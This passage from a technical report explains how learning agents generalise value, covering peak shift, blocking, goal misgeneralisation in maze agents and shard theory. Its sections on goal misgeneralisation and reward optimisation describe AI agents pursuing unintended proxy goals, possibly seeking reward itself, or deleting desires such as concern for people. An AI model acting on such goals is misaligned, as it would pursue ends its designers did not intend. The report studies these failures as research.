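If the agent trains at one situation s until its estimate reaches the target y, the many small updates add up to one large kernel update:

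V(x) ← V(x) + (y − V(s)) · K(x, s) / K(s, s)

If the agent trains at A first, its estimates become 1 at A, 0.6 at B and 0.1 at C. Training at B then corrects the estimate there, which is 0.6 too high. This lowers the estimate by 0.6 at B, by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 at A and by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 at C. If the agent trains at B first, it learns nothing, because its estimate for B is already correct. Training at A then raises the estimate for B to 0.6, although B has never given a reward.

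| Training | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.64 | 0 | −0.08 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | −0.125 |

In both sequences, the agent is right about the situation it trained on last and wrong about the other. It gets both right only with mixed training, where its corrections must add up to 1.56 at A and −0.94 at B, the same values as PreQN's adjusted errors.

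The agent never receives a reward for C, so its estimate for C comes entirely from what it learns about A and B. C resembles B more than it resembles A, so the estimate ends up slightly negative when the agent corrects B last and slightly positive when it learns about A last. If the agent later has to choose between C and something completely unfamiliar, with an estimate of 0, it will avoid C in the first case and pick C in the second.

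The order effect depends on training in long blocks. If the agent keeps alternating between A and B, its estimate for A after each full round is 0.64, 0.87, 0.95 and so on, and all three estimates approach the bottom row of the table. A Gaussian process reaches those values without repetition because it tracks its uncertainty about A. If rewards are noiseless and never change, it reaches 1, 0 and −0.125 in either order.

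### Peak shift

When situations lie along a line, as tones and colours of light do, an unrewarded situation can push the highest estimate away from the rewarded one. Suppose rewards at point 0 have raised the estimate there to 1, and a lack of reward at point 1 has since produced corrections that add up to −0.5. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the estimates are

V(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x−1)²/2)

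| x | −2 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.17 |

The peak is near x = −0.3, where the agent has never been. Moving slightly to the left of 0 loses almost none of the positive value, because the positive curve is flat at its top, but it removes much of the penalty, because the negative curve is steep there. If the unrewarded point were three widths away instead of one, the peak would be less than 0.02 from 0. If the agent trains at both points until its estimates are exactly 1 and 0, the peak moves to about −0.35 and reaches 1.10, which is more than any reward the agent has received.

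Psychologists call this displacement peak shift. In 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a particular longer wavelength. In later tests the birds pecked most at a greener light they had never seen. The standard explanation goes back to Kenneth Spence, who in 1937 described behaviour as the sum of two curves, one of excitation around the rewarded stimulus and one of inhibition around the unrewarded one. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning, notes that on this account, if there is an unrewarded stimulus at the same distance on each side of the rewarded one, the two inhibitory curves should cancel and the peak should stay where it was. It cites an experiment with people that used this arrangement and found no peak shift.

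That result doesn't rule out a second explanation, that the pigeons may have learned to peck at the greener of two lights. An even greener light fits that rule better. With an unrewarded stimulus on both sides, there is no such rule to learn, so both explanations predict that the shift will disappear.

As with the shades of grey earlier, responses at the far end of the line should keep rising if learners follow a rule and eventually fall if they generalize by similarity. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, write that animals typically show the fall and people usually show the steady rise. To test whether people who follow a rule also learn by similarity, they had participants sort patterns of nine coloured circles into two categories that differed slightly in both hue and size. They told each participant whether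 to attend to hue or size. During the test, one group could use their rule on every trial, and the other on only half of the trials. The first group showed a steady rise and the second showed a peak shift. In a later analysis, people in the second group switched between the two patterns depending on whether their rule had applied on the previous trial.

People seem to fall back on similarity when a rule is hard to use. But a steady rise is weaker evidence for a rule than it looks. Lee and Livesey point out that similarity could also produce one, if a very broad kernel put the peak beyond the last stimulus tested.

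### Blocking and other kinds of competition

Blocking is the best-known case in which an earlier reward prevents later learning. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same food. When the animal later hears the tone alone, it responds less than an animal that skipped the first phase, even though both have heard the tone with food equally often.

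The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this with a single formula, which *How common is a common error term* gives as

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of one cue, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, λ is the amount of conditioning that the food can support, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the food. The bracket is a prediction error, and the same error updates the strength of every cue present. The form used in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) is the feature-based update from earlier in this report, with cues as features and without bootstrapping.

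If λ is 1, the light has a strength of 1 after the first phase. When the tone is added, the animal already expects 1, so the error is 0 and the tone's strength stays at 0. Without the first phase, both cues start at 0 and are updated by the same errors, so they end up at 0.5 each if their strengths grow equally fast. If the light's strength grows three times as fast because the light is brighter, it ends up at 0.75 and the tone's at 0.25. Psychologists call this second kind of competition overshadowing.

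The formula also allows a reward to weaken a preference. Suppose the light and the tone have each predicted food on their own, so both have a strength of 1. When the experimenter presents them together with the usual amount of food, the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, and both strengths fall to 0.5. Gershman describes experiments by Rescorla in which animals responded less to each cue after this kind of training. A cue's strength can also become negative. If food follows the light alone but not the light and tone together, the tone's strength has to reach −1 to cancel the light's.

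These effects shape preferences by making a feature's value depend on what accompanied it and on what the learner already knew. But the model gets some histories wrong. Suppose the animal first gets food after the light and tone together, and then after the light alone. The formula changes only the strengths of cues that are present, so it leaves the tone at 0.5, but in experiments responses to the tone fall. Gershman shows that a Kalman filter, which tracks uncertainty much as a Gaussian process does, reproduces this fall. The joint phase is evidence that the two strengths add up to 1, so when the light alone turns out to be worth 1, the filter's estimate for the tone drops toward 0.

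Researchers also dispute how robust blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022) replies in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that their choice of stimuli, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure may explain the failures. The dispute is about animals, since blocking follows from the arithmetic for a learner that uses the formula.

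### Goal misgeneralisation

Overshadowing suggests how an agent could earn every reward and still learn the wrong thing. In the CoinRun experiment from the beginning of this report, the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the reward gave no evidence about which of the two the designers wanted the agent to pursue. A Rescorla–Wagner learner would divide the credit between these two features, giving more to the one that is easier to learn.

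Goal misgeneralisation occurs when training rewards the intended goal, but the agent competently pursues an unintended one in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a goal that imperfectly represents what they want. Correcting the reward fixes misspecification but not misgeneralisation, because in misgeneralisation the reward was already correct.

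*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the two goals diverge substantially elsewhere, training may produce an agent that optimises the unintended one there. Ambiguity makes this failure possible, but the paper's lemma doesn't predict which goal a particular learner will pick up.

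Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions. The training situations must vary enough for the agent to become generally competent, and there must be a proxy that goes along with the reward in training and comes apart from it later. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. Their other experiments produced several kinds. In one, a mouse in a maze always found its cheese in the upper right-hand corner, and when the researchers moved the cheese, it went to the corner anyway. Scattering the cheese over a small region around the corner during training didn't stop this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this maze to test training against worst-case regret.)

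In another maze, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one during training, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had.

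*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found that keys influenced an agent, in this case a language model navigating small grid worlds. The agent solved every maze in which it needed a key to open a locked door, but a key-like object still systematically influenced its behaviour in mazes where the object had no function. The researchers conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress during its training. They did not test this, and the agent was given its task in a prompt rather than learning it from rewards, so the parallel is loose.

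To show that an agent has misgeneralised a goal, we must first show that it has one. Langosco and colleagues test this by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that walked steadily to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. An agent that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7%. The method requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which is feasible for a grid but not for a large environment.

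### Maze agents with two goals in succession

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue. Each agent saw pictures of 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. It earned 1 for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape and lost 0.1 on every other step. The three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made 12 possible goals.

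They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. Then they copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward. All 298 agents were trained with PPO.

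For the test, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put every agent into 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either. During the original training, each maze had only one rewarding object, so the rewards did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between two objects.

The agents' learned preferences, which are distinct from their value estimates, were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. An agent whose choices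 went in circles, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, couldn't have produced such a high figure.

Brown and Young then averaged the scores over all objects with a given feature. Shapes generally influenced an agent's choices more than colours did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But shape did not always outweigh colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

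Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage contained neither. Across the two-stage agents in general, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores than in comparable agents that had never trained on them. Agents that had trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more objects overall.

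When both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new one stayed weak. For example, an agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than it would have without the earlier training. This looks like blocking. The agent already goes to red things, so it reaches the red cross without having to learn anything about crosses. The training curves fit this reading. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, but for some agents it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

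As a result, the order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. Agents often had a much weaker preference for crosses if the cross came second than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

Whether any of this is goal misgeneralisation depends on what the designer wanted. An agent trained on a red diamond has no correct choice between a blue ring and a black cross. But a designer who meant the second stage of training to replace the first would be wrong about what the agent now pursues, and tests with the second goal alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. In shard theory, a leftover influence like the pull towards blue things would be a shard.

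### From a training history to a prediction

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that takes only the sequence of goals as input and predicts the agent's choices. They call it latent policy gradients. In place of the network's 4.8 million parameters, it has ten numbers, w, which change during simulated training. An object has a list φ with a 1 for each of its two features and a 0 for the other eight, and its score is

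v = φ · Sw

S, called the saliency matrix, is a table of fixed numbers that determines how strongly w affects each feature. If the maze has one object, the agent goes to it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). If the maze has two objects, the agent goes to one of them or to neither, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each option's score. The score for neither is 0.

Training raises the quantity

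J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when the agent is undecided. The constant τ determines how much that counts, and so how far short of perfect the agent stays. The gradient of J has three factors:

- The slope of h is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −v. So J changes with p at a rate of 1 − τv.
- The probability p changes with v at a rate of p(1 − p).
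- The score v changes with w in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged.

Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Two things follow from this. Training on one goal moves w along a single line, in the direction Sᵀφ. And it stops when the first factor reaches zero, since p(1 − p) never does, so the goal's final score is always 1/τ. If the goal's score at the start of the stage was v₀, the only point on the line that fits is

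w = w₀ + (1/τ − v₀) Sᵀφ / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The values of w that give the goal a score of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. The next stage has a different goal and so a different surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on that one. Brown and Young describe a training history as a series of these projections. Early goals persist because each projection makes the smallest change to w that reaches the new surface.

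To get the effect on any other object φ′, multiply the change in w by φ′ · S:

change in score = (1/τ − v₀) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

This is the formula from the example with A, B and C, with 1/τ as the target, v₀ as the old estimate, and K(φ′, φ) = φ′ · SSᵀφ as the similarity weight between two objects. The kernel was chosen in that example, but here Brown and Young fitted it by adjusting S until the model's predictions matched the agents' choices. SSᵀ is therefore an estimate of how similarly the trained networks treated two objects. This estimate is indirect because it comes from the agents' behaviour rather than the networks' gradients.

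The diagonal entries of SSᵀ show how strongly each feature drives generalisation. Among the shapes, they are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both rings and pluses, and 3.5 for diamonds. Among the colours, they are 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. The other entries show how training on one feature affects an agent's preference for another. The entry for crosses and rings is −1.5, so training on crosses makes an agent avoid rings somewhat. The entry for diamonds and circles is 1.3, so training on diamonds increases an agent's preference for circles, a shape no agent had trained on.

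The table works through an example with a red diamond and a red cross. It uses the fitted value τ = 0.698, which makes the final score of a goal 1.43. For simplicity, all scores start at 0, although the fitted model starts slightly below that. Each entry is a feature's contribution to an object's score.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
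| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two rows match what the agents did, with the cross outweighing red and red outweighing the diamond. The third row shows blocking. The agent begins the second stage with a score of 0.60 for the red cross, so it has less left to learn, and the cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all of its score, which is persistence. The last two rows show the order effect, since the cross is worth more than twice as much when it comes first.

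When the maze contains a distractor, each update also moves w away from the distractor's features, to the extent that the agent still goes to it. The distractor is like situation B in the earlier example, where a lack of reward lowered the estimates for anything similar. The updates no longer follow a single line, and the projection formula doesn't apply.

### How much the order explains

The model has 57 adjustable numbers (55 in S, plus τ and the starting value of w), shared across all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with four variants. The first ignores the order of the stages and trains on both goals at once. The second scores pairs of features as well as single ones but allows no spillover between features. The third only removes the spillover, and the fourth uses only the final stage of training. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the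 observed ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss on unseen histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No spillover | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

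The full model did best in every test, including one where Brown and Young fitted it to agents without distractors and tested it on agents with them. Its loss barely rose on histories it hadn't seen. It predicted the direction of an agent's preference in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects, leaving out episodes that reached neither.

Brown and Young also fitted a score for every feature to each agent's own choices, using 2,980 numbers and no knowledge of its training. This fit had a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for a model that adds up feature scores. The full model, with a loss of 0.151, achieves about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that such a model can make. Giving each agent a separate score for every object, instead of adding up feature scores, lowers the loss to 0.092, so a fair part of what the agents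 prefer concerns whole objects and not their colour or shape.

The weak point is the comparison with the model that ignores order, which gets about 88% of the possible improvement, almost as much as the full model. The history matters, because a model that uses only the last stage gets about 67%. But which goals an agent has trained on matters much more than which came first. Brown and Young acknowledge this and suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the order effects.

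The experiment's design probably understates how much order can matter. Among the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had two goals with no feature in common, and 8 had the same goal twice. Only the other 40 had the kind of overlap that produced strong order effects. The last column of the table is also more favourable to the full model. Single-stage agents have no order to ignore, so the two models are the same when Brown and Young fit them to those agents. All of the difference on two-stage agents, 0.185 against 0.202, then comes from how the models combine the stages. When the order-blind model is also fitted to two-stage agents, it makes up most of that difference.

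It is unclear how far the results extend beyond these mazes. All the agents used the same kind of network and learned with PPO, and none had more than two stages of training. Brown and Young call methods that learn action values, such as deep Q-learning, an important next test. There is reason to expect different results from these methods, because bootstrapping teaches value networks to separate situations, and an agent whose updates spread less should transfer less from one goal to another. It is also unclear how well the results apply to language models, which go through many more than two stages of training and whose goals aren't simple combinations of a colour and a shape.

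### Colour, shape and the random seed

The finding that shape outweighs colour conflicts with an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to investigate this (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They found that shrinking the picture to the size the agent received had made lines invisible about half of the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. Even with that problem fixed, most of 100 agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

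When a green line replaced the red one, many of the agents switched to the line. The switch came from how a screen encodes colour, not from a preference for shape. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the agent receives red, green and blue as three separate pictures. An agent that finds the yellow line by looking at the green picture will see a green line there too, but not a red one. Which picture an agent relied on was arbitrary, and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on, could change it. With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

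This is only part of the explanation. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it used shape to some extent. In another set of 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

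Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds, since every feature appears in many agents. This argument holds for averages, such as the overall strength of shape, the persistence of early goals and the weakness of a new feature next to a familiar one, but not for individual agents. If another seed can reverse a preference, the agent that kept pursuing blue things after training on a red cross may have done so partly by luck, and a model based only on an agent's sequence of goals can't predict the part due to luck.

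## From value estimates to what an agent cares about

Brown and Young's maze agents kept heading for blue things after blue things no longer brought reward. Shard theory treats such leftover tendencies as what an agent's values are normally made of. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in their 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*, and they expect it to apply to artificial agents too. They define a shard as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", meaning a learned influence on decisions that past rewards strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those in which the rewards came.

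### The juice example

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The baby grabs a pouch, drinks and tastes sugar. Innate circuitry responds with a reward, which strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as those that turned the sight of the pouch into a grab. When another pouch comes within reach, the same computations fire again. Later the pouch is across the room, and the baby is rewarded for moving around to find it and for keeping track of where it might be. The computations strengthened by these rewards form a "juice shard".

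Meanwhile, the baby is learning a world model by predicting what it will see and hear. Juice becomes a concept in that model, and the shard comes to depend on the concept instead of on one view of a pouch. Once the baby can plan, the shard makes it more likely to choose plans that end in juice, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding. Rewards from toys or adults' attention build other shards in other situations.

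According to this argument, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations fire again in similar situations. Because the agent gets rewards for different things in different places, it would end up with several values tied to situations rather than the single goal of obtaining reward.

### What a reward strengthens

The claim about strengthening comes close to describing the policy-gradient update. Reward enters that update only through the advantage, and the formula does not require the agent to represent reward or aim at it.

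Still, reward doesn't always strengthen "the computations that led to it", or only those. A fully expected reward has an advantage of zero and strengthens nothing, so only surprising rewards build shards. The update also changes every parameter that would make an action more likely, whether or not the action helped to earn the reward. If a language model trained with GRPO writes a correct answer that contains a pointless detour, the detour gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. Only further attempts, some without the detour, can separate the two.

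Turner developed the point about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns only choices, so a reward optimiser needs no internal representation of reward. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The restriction matters because predicted reward directly guides a Q-learning agent's choices.

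Even for PPO, the formula shows only that training doesn't have to produce a reward optimiser. In training, the pizza and the reward arrive together, as the coin and the end wall did in CoinRun. Critics add that varied training should favour caring about reward itself, because pizza may predict reward in one task and juice may predict it in another, but the reward signal is present in all of them.

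Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives reasons to expect otherwise in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He calls one of them "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same rewards. By then the child already expects the rewards, so blocking keeps the brain signals from becoming attractive.

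The Rescorla–Wagner formula shows how much this order matters. Suppose an agent practises ten tasks, each with its own object and a reward of 1. The agent also notices the reward signal itself in every task. The signal and the objects start with a value of 0 and learn equally fast. In one history, the agent has a concept of the signal from the start. In the other, it masters nine tasks before it acquires the concept, then practises all ten together.

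| History | Strength of the reward signal | Strength of each object |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of reward from the start | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Concept of reward after nine tasks | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If the agents' choices follow these strengths, the agent with the first history is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition and the agent with the second isn't, although both predict every reward correctly. If an agent had only one task and had the concept from the start, the signal and the object would get 0.5 each. So the critics are right that variety favours the signal, but it does so only if the agent has the concept early enough.

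Byrnes also expects credit to go mainly to whatever comes slightly before the error, which favours the candy over the signal, and perhaps to simple sensory features over abstract ones. He therefore thinks a weak desire for reward, alongside many other desires, is more likely than a desire for reward alone. That seems reasonable for people, but it is less reassuring for language models, which are trained on text about reward long before reinforcement learning starts. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models can learn from their training text the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward.

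### Several values, or values bound to situations?

Because different situations share parameters, computations strengthened in one fire again in others, and the similarity weight determines how strongly. The resulting values need not stay tied to particular situations. Rewards from different situations produce separate preferences if the weights between those situations are low, but the preferences merge if the weights are high.

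There is decent evidence that one agent can have several values, but weaker evidence that situations switch them on and off. Brown and Young's agents were drawn to several colours and shapes at once, but they kept those preferences wherever the features appeared, from maze to maze. Turner later studied a maze-solving network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner where cheese used to be, which is closer to what the theory requires. The CoinRun agent that kept moving right looks more like it had a single value in every situation.

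### Making "similar" precise

Pope and Turner's definition doesn't specify when two reinforcement events are similar. Without a criterion for similarity, almost any behaviour can be explained after the fact, because some previously rewarded situation will resemble the present one in some respect.

Turner answers that shard theory does rule things out. In the obedience experiments, an authoritative man in a lab coat got people to follow cruel orders. Shard theory would have trouble explaining it if a chihuahua had the same effect, because people's histories of rewarded deference don't involve chihuahuas. That is true, but common sense predicts the same thing, and we are also using common sense to judge which situations are similar. A real test needs a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Brown and Young came close when they fitted their model to agents with one stage of training and then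 predicted the choices of agents with two.

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori proposes a measure based on the network's internals. It replaces "reinforcement events" with the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes, and counts two updates as similar if they fall in the same cluster. To find the clusters, Drori would use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each input from a few of them. Each direction is a cluster, and one update can belong to several. A shard is then one of these directions, which a researcher could compute.

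The proposal fits well with similarity weights. Take two value updates that start from the same parameters. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives

α² δ₁δ₂ K(s₁, s₂)

where K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. The updates point in similar directions when the network treats the situations as alike and the surprises have the same sign. Drori's clusters would therefore reflect the network's own similarity weights. They might also put a pleasant surprise about juice and a disappointment about juice in different clusters, which may not be what Pope and Turner had in mind.

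Drori lists three obstacles:

- **Storage.** Each update is as long as the list of parameters, so saving enough of them takes a huge amount of memory. Researchers could record only some of the parameters, or train the autoencoder alongside the agent and keep only recent updates.
- **Size of the autoencoder.** For a model with 4 billion parameters, a list of just 500 directions already contains 2 trillion numbers. Low-rank methods, which build large tables from much smaller ones, could shrink this.
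- **Sparsity.** An update might not break down into a manageable number of directions, say about 100. Drori is hopeful because Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes language models very sparsely.

Drori ends by suggesting that maybe someone should try it. Nobody seems to have published an attempt on reinforcement learning updates. The closest work is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which decomposed the gradients from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Rosser fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, on 5,000 instructions with model answers, and computed the gradient for each example. To make this manageable, Rosser trained only 2.2 million added parameters and compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers. Rosser then used a sparse method to find 500 directions, or "atoms".

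Most of the atoms were poor clusters. Rosser scored each one by the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 examples, where 1 means they all point the same way. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The highest-scoring atoms were easy to interpret and covered tasks such as short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672) and simple arithmetic (0.643). They grouped examples by how the model had to respond, not by subject. If reinforcement learning updates cluster in the same way, a decomposition might find a "grabbing" shard more readily than a "juice" shard.

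Rosser also added atoms to the model's parameters, or subtracted them, to see whether its behaviour changed. One atom could raise the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, or cut it to 0%. Another stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done on half of the test questions. So these directions can control behaviour. But the bulleted-list atom had a coherence of only 0.103, while the yes-or-no atom, with a coherence of 0.647, made the associated behaviour just 12 percentage points more frequent. Coherence, which measures how tightly an atom's examples cluster, is therefore apparently a poor guide to how much the atom affects behaviour. A preference for bullet points is also very different from a value, so Drori's idea remains untested for values.

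### Does a value network already do this?

The Go program AlphaGo has a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that evaluates positions. Both are sensitive to context, as neural networks generally are. A value network for the baby could give juice a high estimate before breakfast and a low one after three glasses. It isn't obvious that calling parts of this network shards adds anything.

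This objection is right that shards are a way of describing a trained network, not an extra component. But the value network is the wrong place to look for them, because shard theory is about learned preferences, which didn't match the critic's estimates in CoinRun. The shard description adds the prediction that a network contains several influences that training can strengthen or weaken somewhat separately. An analysis like Drori's could show that this prediction is false.

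### Planning, reflection and imitation

Planning can spread value much further than similarity can. Suppose a child's estimate for a kitchen with juice is 10, and a shop the child has never entered has a similarity weight of 0.1 with the kitchen. Similarity alone gives the shop an estimate of 1. If the child can work out that five steps in the shop lead to a situation as good as the kitchen, and γ is 0.9, planning gives the shop an estimate of 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. The shop itself doesn't need to resemble the kitchen if the plan ends in a situation that does.

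Shard theory allows for this, since shards attach to concepts and bid for plans. Its proponents also expect the more strategic shards to gain power. A shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from the sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never activates there, isn't reinforced and loses influence. This answers the objection, but it means that a mature agent's values might no longer be local. They could be a few broad goals, much like those in the view that shard theory was meant to replace.

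An agent that can reflect on its desires and modify itself might delete any desire it doesn't endorse, including a concern for people, just as many people would delete their craving for junk food if they could. Shard theorists reply that the same training that produces an agent's desires also produces its preferences about them, so trainers can shape those preferences too. This is possible in principle, but in practice a trainer can guess what an agent is thinking about when it reaches for an object and can't when it is examining its own desires.

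Shard theory also has problems as an account of humans. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a critique from psychology and neuroscience, accepts that conditioning depends on context. In one experiment it describes, colours that had earned people money kept capturing their attention. But people also direct their attention according to their plans, and they learn by imitation and from what others tell them. On this account, most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from others, not from their own rewards. For example, someone on a diet can start to reach for juice and then choose water instead, without ever having had a bad experience with juice.

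The same critique casts doubt on the idea that strategic shards win. If a conscious plan to eat well always beat the desire for sweets, nobody would struggle with a diet, and addiction shows how badly such plans can fail. Another of its objections is that a dog with a human child's experiences would still have a dog's values, so the learner's structure matters as well as its history. Genetic studies have also found that traits such as political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying what it learns to value. Together, these objections leave conditioning as one of several sources of human values, a much smaller role than Pope and Turner claimed.

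### Other places to look for values

Byrnes distinguishes parts of the process that shard theory conflates. He imagines an agent with desires and a small demon that edits them. The demon represents the learning rule, and the desires represent the learned value function and reward predictions. The agent's desires attach to things in its world model, but the demon sees only the reward and how satisfied the agent is. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire, using crude rules to guess which part of the agent's thinking was responsible.

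The agent and the demon together form a system that pursues reward, but the agent itself pursues candy, friendship or whatever else the demon has made attractive. This extends Turner's conclusion to agents that plan with an explicit world model, which his essay doesn't cover. Byrnes also expects the agent's desires to conflict, because the demon edits one piece at a time and doesn't understand the world. The same plan can therefore look attractive under one description and unattractive under another. For example, a person may want to get up early or stay in bed another hour, depending on how they think about the morning.

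According to the philosopher Aronowitz, part of what people value lies in how they divide up their options. In Aronowitz's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans a meal she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?" Someone who asked "spicy or mild?" might choose a different meal.

Suppose a spicy meat dinner is worth 4 to Masha, a mild meat dinner 8, a spicy dairy dinner 9 and a mild dairy dinner 1. If she keeps one estimate for meat and one for dairy, meat averages 6 and dairy 5, so she has meat. If she groups the dinners by spice instead, with the same rewards and learning rule, spicy averages 6.5 and mild 4.5, so she has something spicy.

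People's groupings come partly from places, habits and values they have since given up, so the groupings can outlast the values that once justified them. The old rules still affect what Masha eats, though whether she "still values" them is partly a question about words. One could object that grouping is only a tool, and that an efficient agent would choose its groups to serve its values. Aronowitz grants that this is possible in principle, and doesn't apply the argument to ideal agents.

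De Font-Reaulx proposes that all these desires come from the mind's attempt to estimate a single hidden quantity, "basic value". Reward signals are evidence about this quantity, much as signals from the retina are evidence about an object's distance. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less as soon as they read that it has 600 calories, without receiving any new reward. Directly stimulating one's own reward system would be like creating an optical illusion, because an agent that knows where the signal comes from can discount it.

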